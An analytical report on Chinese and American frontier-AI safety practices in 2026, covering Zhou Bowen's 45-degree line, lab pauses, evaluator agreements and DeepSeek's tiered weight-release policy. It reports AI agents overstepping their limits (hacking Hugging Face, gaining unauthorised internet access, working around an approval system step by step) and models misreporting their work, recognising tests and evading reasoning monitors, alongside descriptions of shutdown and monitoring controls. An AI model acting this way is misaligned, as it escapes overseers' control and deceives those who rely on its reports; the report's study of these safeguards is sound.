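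Liang's silence on safety at the funding meeting is fairly weak evidence of what he believes about it. The investors didn't ask about safety either. They asked most about whether DeepSeek could train models on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk suggests only that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of the AI race, and he may have views on loss of control that he saw no reason to share with those investors. Still, he explained DeepSeek's purpose, strategy and research plan at length without mentioning safety, which is hard to imagine Amodei doing.

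### The 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, made the best-known Chinese statement about how much attention safety should get. Zhou, who previously worked for IBM and the online retailer JD.com, proposed at the World AI Conference in July 2024 that safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would follow a 45-degree line.

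The graph makes it easy to see when a lab is neglecting safety, but the rule could mean either that the capability and safety scores should rise by the same amount or that they should be equal. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 for capability and 40 for safety. If the next version gains 20 points on each, the lab has moved at 45 degrees, but safety is still 20 points behind. For the scores to be equal, safety would have to gain 40 points while capability gained 20. A lab that prefers the first reading can claim to be following the rule even if safety never catches up.

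The scores also depend on who writes the tests. A developer that added a hundred easy safety questions could move its model up the graph without making it any safer. As with the pass marks for Chinese chatbots, an average can hide a serious failure on one risk. Equal progress in safety and capability may not be enough, because the harm a model can do may grow faster than its capability score.

Zhou Bowen and his co-authors paired the line with a "causal ladder" of safety methods. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the ladder's three layers. The lowest contains methods that make a model approximately aligned, such as training on examples of good answers. The middle layer adds ways for people to intervene in the system, and in the top layer the model reflects on its own actions and on human values. Logogram questions where some methods are placed and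 notes that interpretability, which is on the ladder, is still more a research goal than a finished tool. It concludes that the ladder identifies useful areas of research but is not a detailed plan. It also credits Zhou Bowen with supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China.

Others have since used the idea to measure models. Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, runs a public website that plots 47 leading models by capability and safety, using tests for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The host of Cognitive Revolution found China visibly below the line, and says that people in the field there didn't much dispute it. He says OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American advantage, and thinks the comparison between the countries would be much less clear without them.

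Zhou Bowen's idea has been popular among people who study and measure safety. A company leader who adopted it would have to spend more on safety when the scores fell behind, or hold back a model until they recovered. Liang attached no such condition to DeepSeek's next model when he described his plans to investors. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, another state-backed laboratory, has similarly called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted anyone would manage it. Logogram notes that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

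### What the Asia Society heard in Shanghai

Two years after Zhou Bowen's speech, three contributors to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis attended the same conference and asked people there about safety, among other things (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the part about the labs, found that they generally treated safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

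Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions were making the problem worse, because a lab short of computing power has less available for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

All of this comes from Graylin's conversations with unnamed people. Readers can't tell how many labs he heard from, how senior the speakers were, or whether the people who complained about chips worked on safety. Their companies also had a clear interest in the argument. The most frequent Chinese request at the conference, by Graylin's ranking, was for the United States to take firms off its sanctions and export-control lists.

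Graylin's findings can't be attributed to particular leaders either. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Robin Li of the search company Baidu, Wu Yonghui of ByteDance's Seed research group and the heads of AI at Tencent run very different businesses. Any of them might be an exception to what he heard, as Zhipu once was.

Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the same account, was more optimistic. He saw a major change in thinking since the previous year's conference. He wrote that anquan had more often meant public safety and social stability, but that this was beginning to change. Leading developers had taken part in technical workshops with safety institutes and standards bodies, and he thought Xi's speech showed that outsiders should take China's safety researchers seriously.

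The two accounts are mostly about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Triolo's best example is Zhou Bowen, who presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development. But Triolo found little public evidence that Zhou's Shanghai laboratory could legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. China's safety testers could therefore be getting better while the labs that build its models regard testing as a chore.

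### Reasons for saying little

Some people at the Shanghai conference attributed weak testing to a shortage of chips, and the shortage is real. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports figures from Liang's meeting. He needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a model as large as the leading American ones, but Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8%. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

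A chip shortage could explain a thin safety report, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive from saying that testing matters. More chips also might not lead to more testing. OpenAI had far more computing power than its Chinese competitors when its managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests. Liang complained about the shortage at length, but he connected it with the size of DeepSeek's models, not with their safety.

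Fear of the authorities is another possibility. Logogram says that prominent people in China generally avoid stating views that conflict with Communist Party guidelines. Regulators also have a great deal of power over AI companies. According to Cognitive Revolution, regulators are in contact with the companies every week and sometimes every day, and in 2023 they kept finished chatbots off the market for about six months while officials wrote the rules.

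Yet Chinese scientists have said alarming things about AI in public without any obvious penalty. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. As Logogram points out, he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he had some incentive to say this. Many of these remarks were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of 360, has also been warning about loss of control for years.

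Chinese company leaders also discuss AGI openly. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) describes a January 2026 AGI summit where Tang Jie appeared with Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen. Tang had just led Zhipu through a successful stock market listing in Hong Kong, so the company's talk of superalignment had evidently not ruined its prospects.

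A general warning from a professor does carry less risk than a specific one from a chief executive. If a founder said that his own chatbot might deceive its testers, the regulator could ask why it was on the market. Legal risk may well explain why company leaders avoid such admissions in public. It is a less convincing explanation for Liang's private meeting, where, according to ChinaTalk, he was unguarded enough to say that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" even with a state investment fund present.

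Commercial pressure is a better explanation at some labs than at others for why leaders say little about safety. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little in China and that Chinese labs increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. Their leaders therefore have good reason to talk about price and performance. But overseas customers also worry about leaks and unreliable agents, so a lab might win business by talking about safety, as Anthropic has. The explanation fits Liang poorly, because he told investors that it would be a very long time before DeepSeek turned fully to making money, and he still left safety out.

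The host of Cognitive Revolution has a different theory: company leaders regard the subject as the government's responsibility. In his view, officials set the standards, companies meet them, and both sides consider this a proper division of labour. A company that published its own rules on extreme risks would be close to overstepping. This would explain why the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments did not write their frameworks. It is also consistent with what Graylin heard about compliance and with companies' habit of making safety pledges jointly. However, the host calls this his best guess, and his sources in China were anonymous, as Graylin's were.

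State shareholdings are a much weaker form of the same explanation. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned, but the national AI fund paid 1 billion yuan for only about 0.2% of the company, based on the valuation Sinocism gives. The government influences DeepSeek through its power to regulate the company and its support for Chinese chips, and such a small stake adds little to that influence.

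If lab leaders are leaving the subject to the state, they can be expected to start talking about loss of control once officials do, and in similar words. Xi's speech in July 2026 gave them an opportunity to do so. That change would be as hard to interpret as companies' use of official phrases. Zhipu's talk of superalignment is slightly more informative because no rule required it, and some Chinese labs' announcements later in 2026 make a stricter test possible.

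Some leaders may not believe in the danger. According to Graylin, Chinese labs think of AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. Leaders who expect that kind of AI have less reason to fear losing control of it than those who expect a superintelligence. A professor who has published extensively on AI safety told the host of Cognitive Revolution that his colleagues don't swap estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch, and asked whether Americans really do.

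Liang evidently takes powerful AI seriously, because he expects models to build their own successors. He expects this to happen step by step, and people who believe that may assume there will be time to notice and fix problems. That position is reasonable, and many American researchers hold it. It would be more reassuring if he had explained what DeepSeek would look for at each step and what it would do if it found something wrong.

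Companies that say little about safety in public may still follow the subject closely. According to Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company, which it doesn't name, runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and files a report on them. The company's motive could be worry about its own models or curiosity about its competitors.

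## July to December 2026: American labs pause training and delay models

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more cases of their agents trying to reach outside systems without permission. On 30 September OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended behaviour by its agents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to access federal, state and local government websites without being told to.

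California later sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The two labs that talked most about alignment now had to explain public alignment failures, and both slowed parts of their work.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Length |
|---|---|---|
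| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises embedded outside evaluators | No end date |
| 20 September | An incident leads OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days |
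| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | About seven weeks until its replacement |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused internal use of one model, which it described in a July post about models that work for long periods. The model had worked around an approval system through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions.

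For two weeks in the August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's frontier safety framework. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones.

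OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from doing research jobs that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. By pausing, OpenAI kept the kind of promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. It also classified its own model as Critical knowing that this would trigger the pause, although a lab in that position has an obvious reason to rate its model just below the threshold. But the pause came a month after a widely reported break-in, when continuing as normal would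 also have damaged OpenAI's reputation.

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

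### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, after its researchers raised concerns (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)). The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

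It isn't clear that the replacement fixed the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the system card that OpenAI published with the new model. GPT-6.2 scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

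These results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. But OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse in that respect than the version customers already had. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results, which gave Mowshowitz most of his material.

### OpenAI's new controls

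OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. At several points during training, it now requires a "safety case", a documented argument with evidence that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases. It trains frontier models in environments with no live internet connection.

A system called Control Room can stop any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider, the software that runs a model needs authorization from Control Room before producing output, so staff can block a job without relying on the job's own off switch. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system is working again.

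The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide. Fortune reported that under the August rules, monitors had 30 minutes to alert staff after detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the job. So an agent could continue for up to an hour after detection. The newer system also lets a monitoring model order a stop itself, which could be much faster.

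The internet ban does not apply in the same way once OpenAI's employees start using a model. IT之家 notes that the model can then access the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. This gives the model more opportunities to cause damage, and OpenAI relies more at that stage on alignment, along with monitoring and other safeguards.

### From "no need to pause" to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

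Anthropic was slower to change course. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, it argued that its safeguards were strong enough to continue, citing a 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By 31 August, Anthropic had halted some evaluations and paused some training environments, as it described in "Improving our alignment and security efforts".

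On 12 September Amodei went further. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that investing in safety was no longer sufficient and that companies also had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He had three proposals:

1. Companies would take in "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would agree on a pace for development.
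3. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Altman promised to match that commitment, Musk endorsed the essay, and Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

On 29 September Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment and White House disapproval.

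### What the evaluators can see

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying models' internal computations during training.

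Under Apollo's terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

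This arrangement is much better than a test that the company designs and reports itself. But Mowshowitz points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised, because OpenAI decides what each evaluator needs to see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he finds that Anthropic hasn't fully kept its promise either, and he thinks both companies discovered they had trade secrets to protect.

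The episode gives some support to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", since Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day. But OpenAI attributed the evaluators to the White House accord rather than to Altman's pledge. Regulators were also putting pressure on OpenAI by then, so competition with Anthropic may have been only part of the reason.

### The speed limit on self-improvement

Both companies published longer proposals on 30 November (1 December in China). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety requirements that tighten as models become more capable. He still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

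The speed limit addresses what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. METR had recently found that Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company used AI in its own research, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would stop a lab from using a much better frontier model for capability research until 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety research.

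How much the wait slows a lab depends on how useful the new model is. If the model makes research s times as fast and the lab has to wait w days to use it, the next generation arrives w × (1 − 1/s) days later than it would have:

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days later | 20 days later | 30 days later |
| 3 times | 9 days later | 40 days later | 60 days later |
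| 10 times | 13 days later | 54 days later | 81 days later |

The rule slows a lab only slightly while AI speeds up its research modestly, and it slows the lab more as AI takes over more of the work. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But the rule can't delay research by more than the waiting period it imposes, so at today's rate of speedup, Anthropic's 14-day version is closer to a trial of the procedure than a serious restraint.

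Anthropic's more expensive step was to delay the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. Axios had reported a postponement of pretraining six days before the essay, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

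In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each capability threshold, and the first test would focus mainly on whether people could still monitor the model.

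OpenAI prefers to define the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and improving that probability to 1 in 10 lowers its perplexity to 10. OpenAI published its own models' progress on this measure even though the information was commercially sensitive.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for safety rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A model could also become much better at hacking through reinforcement learning, the kind of training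 OpenAI paused in August, without predicting text any better.

### Money, people and computing power

Anthropic gave the clearest headcount. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior team leaders. If "dozens" means about 50, that is roughly 150 people. Employees would know if the moves hadn't happened, but "safety and security" is a broad category. For example, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Any company with valuable secrets would want that done, and it is quite different from finding out whether a model deceives people.

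OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web. That happens to match the percentage in its 2023 Superalignment pledge, which was a budget for alignment research rather than the overhead of a safeguard. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a job needs, monitoring jobs that account for half of OpenAI's computing use would raise its total use by 10%.

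Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a dollar figure for its pauses in the announcements that the press reported. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

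A rough estimate for Anthropic is possible. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or $1.25 billion a week. Suppose that:

- the next model comes out a full six weeks late
- it would have raised sales by 20%
- Anthropic never recovers the lost sales

The delay would then cost Anthropic $1.5 billion in revenue (6 weeks × $1.25 billion × 20%). With an increase of 10% instead of 20%, the loss would be $750 million, and with 50% it would be $3.75 billion. If the smaller projects saved two of the six weeks, the $1.5 billion estimate would fall to $1 billion. Anthropic would lose less profit than revenue, because it wouldn't have to pay to serve those customers.

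The estimate leaves out customers who go to a competitor and stay there. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers had alternatives. Losing 2% of its revenue for good would cost Anthropic another $1.3 billion a year.

Time is a better guide than sales to what OpenAI lost. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, so it would have lost about 7% of its annual research computing if every research chip had stood idle. The actual loss was smaller because other work continued. The extra wait for its largest run and the shelving of GPT-6.1 were further setbacks.

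### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics noticed how much money the companies were raising while issuing these warnings. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its listing until 2027.

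Zhou Hongyi and Jensen Huang had already questioned the labs' motives in general terms. The conservative site Hot Air argued more specifically in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the outside evaluators Amodei wants would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let established labs shut out newcomers.

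Anthropic's share price partly supports the critics. The shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to a CNBC report cited in Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the rise added around $75 billion, fifty times the middle estimate of what the delay cost. If a fiftieth of the rise came from investors' approval of the delay, the delay paid for itself, and a company indifferent to safety might have done the same. But the shares had been unstable since the listing, and some investors would have known about the delay already, so a single day's trading can't show why they bought.

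The timing fits the marketing theory less well. Amodei's first essay could have helped sell Anthropic's shares, but the second appeared eleven days after the company collected the money. Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. OpenAI told the public that its newest model didn't reliably stay within its authority, an awkward admission to make to businesses deciding whether to give the model access to their files.

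The incidents are also poor advertising. A warning that future AI may surpass humanity makes the company building it look impressive, but a break-in at another company leads to lawsuits, and California is using the one at Hugging Face against OpenAI. Hugging Face was a real victim and had no interest in promoting OpenAI's models, so at least that danger was not invented.

Le Pogam's objection about newcomers is weaker against the speed limit than against compulsory audits. The wait would apply when a lab trains a model that significantly advances the frontier, so it would most restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. A start-up several months behind could use its newest model immediately. The audits could still favour established companies in the way the investor Marc Andreessen described.

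Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics than its share price. 爱范儿 reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said Amodei's public position conflicted with some of the company's past lobbying. A draft bill Anthropic had promoted would have narrowed the government's power to intervene in AI development and limited regulation by the states. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. When Congress considers a real bill, Anthropic's lobbying on it will be harder to dismiss as publicity than either essay.

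Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hasn't explained how the company would find that out. The delayed model is a smaller test of the same promise. If Anthropic hasn't finished its security and alignment work by January, it will have to either extend the delay, under scrutiny from public shareholders, or accept a lower standard than the one it announced.

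## September to December 2026: Chinese labs set up alignment teams and release limits

By December 2026, six Chinese AI developers had taken steps to address frontier risk, which most Chinese company leaders had left to the state. ByteDance created an alignment department, and DeepSeek published conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. Zhipu released a model in stages, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent reduced how much some of their models could help hackers.

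### ByteDance's alignment department

ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, told staff by email that it was forming a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The newspaper The Paper reported this on 13 October, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】字節跳動Seed成立安全與對齊部門，加強智能體風險防範*. Yan Lin heads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. Seed planned to move its Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team into the department.

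ByteDance's AI safety and alignment department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests, carry out alignment training and monitor risks, according to 联合早报's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. It will also work on preventing models from contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on keeping agents within the authority that users give them. "Alignment" here therefore covers much more than filtering forbidden content.

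Chinese developers had mostly handled alignment as part of company-wide compliance. ByteDance's alignment staff will now work alongside the people who train the models and can suggest changes before a model is finished. But Wu is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable, so he would have to decide what to do if Yan wanted to delay one.

The Paper described Seed as the first frontier AI lab in China with a separate department for safety and alignment. That may be right for commercial labs, although the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already had a large group of safety researchers. A lab can also employ such researchers without giving them a department, so having the first department is not strong evidence that Seed does more safety work than its competitors.

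ByteDance had formed another department with "safety" in its name two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit led by the former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei, at the same level as Seed. Its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data, which can affect a model's safety but is different from testing whether an agent will exceed its authority.

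### Ten researchers and an unspecified budget

On its recruitment page, Seed invites "10 top researchers worldwide" to advance capabilities and safety "in tandem", an idea close to Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line. The jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. According to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, the research will include automated searches for vulnerabilities, test environments for agents, and tools for monitoring and explaining what models do.

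Even if ten researchers each cost $2 million a year, the $20 million total would not be a large expense for ByteDance. The department's other staff already worked at the company, so outsiders will need to see whether the department keeps growing and whether the transferred staff do different work.

Seed's promise of resources could be worth much more, depending on what it means. IT Masters Mag quotes Seed as promising long-term resources and support appropriate to frontier-model research. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* describes a stronger promise, of computing power and research resources comparable to those of frontier-model teams.

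Suppose 500 people train Seed's models on 50,000 chips, and the new department has 50 staff. The department would get 5,000 chips if "comparable" means the same number per person, or 50,000 if it means the same total. Under the weaker version, Seed might only have to provide enough chips to run experiments on a large model. OpenAI at least gave a percentage when it promised computing power to its Superalignment team, and people still disagreed about what it owed.

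Seed also has a commercial reason for the department. It describes safety and alignment as core capabilities that will determine whether companies can use models on a large scale. Zuckerberg makes a similar argument about AI assistants. Even a company that wanted only to sell reliable agents would have good reason to pay for much of this work. The work on biological and nuclear threats is better evidence of a wider concern, because few customers would choose an agent for its results on those tests.

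### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing "systemic risk", its term for frontier risk. As 程 reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the 12-page document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In May, Liang Wenfeng had described his plans for AGI to investors without discussing its dangers.

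In each area, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates the difference between ability and tendency with deception. A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is less dangerous than one that deceives them whenever doing so helps with a task.

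DeepSeek compares each new model with two sets of reference models, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models, and assigns it a tier in each area:

| Tier | Comparison with the reference models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses how close the model is to its red lines, applies strict safeguards and considers a staged release; its ethics committee approves |
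| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | The red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally; its ethics committee approves |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer the model through its website or API, the connection that other companies' software uses. On its own servers, DeepSeek can filter answers and update the filters after finding a problem, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. DeepSeek therefore tests models without the filters before publishing the weights. 刘 says this testing applies to every open-weight candidate, while 程 lists it among the extra conditions for L2.

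DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company can invite outside experts. Government measures already require ethics committees, so having one is weak evidence of DeepSeek's priorities. The committee's authority to refuse a weight release could be more significant if the committee uses it.

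### One model's path through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and tests it without filters. On an invented scale, where higher scores mean more dangerous abilities, it gets these results:

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
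| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek classifies models separately in each area rather than by an overall ranking. The new model's cyberattack score would therefore put it under the strictest rule, even though it is unremarkable in most other respects and its average score of 55 is well below the frontier average of 71.

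DeepSeek then compares the model with its red line for cyberattacks. Suppose its experts put the line at 90 and estimate the remaining risk at 82. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 points, the risk might be as high as 87, which leaves a margin of 3. If it could be wrong by 10, the risk might be as high as 92, which is over the line, so there would be no reliable margin. Under the policy, DeepSeek records how uncertain its estimates are, but people at the company still have to decide how much margin is enough.

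If they decide the margin is sufficient, DeepSeek documents it and asks the committee to approve publishing the weights. Otherwise, it can delay the release, use a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. Retraining might lower the cyberattack score to 78 and move the model into L2. The model would still need a red-line analysis and committee approval, but not the documented margin that L3 requires.

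DeepSeek might offer the original model through its website in the meantime. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that approval for the website or API doesn't automatically allow DeepSeek to publish the weights.

A competitor's release could also change the result. If another lab published the weights of a model that scored 60 for manipulation, DeepSeek's score of 58 would count as L1 instead of L2, although its model would be no safer. This makes some sense, because someone planning a manipulation campaign could download the more dangerous model instead. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

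The problem is that every lab can make the same argument. If one lab gets approval for a model at 60, the others treat anything below 60 as L1, and a later approval raises the level again. DeepSeek's policy covers a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as the amount it adds by itself. That could limit the problem if the committee gave the cumulative contribution enough weight.

### What DeepSeek still decides for itself

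DeepSeek staff choose the reference models, run the tests and decide what counts as a sufficient margin. According to a passage of the policy quoted by Actualno, the red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. That is reasonable when nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, but it also makes it easier for DeepSeek to move a line when a valuable model gets too close to it.

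DeepSeek keeps the record of an L3 safety margin internal, and most or all of the committee members work at the company. Some come from the product and operations teams, which may be under pressure to release a model. DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep rules they set for themselves once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

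DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card for each general-purpose model, which would make parts of the policy easier to check. In each card, DeepSeek will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the test results, including any from outsiders, and explain its decision to release the model. Outsiders can download published weights and run their own tests without filters, which they can't do with Claude or GPT.

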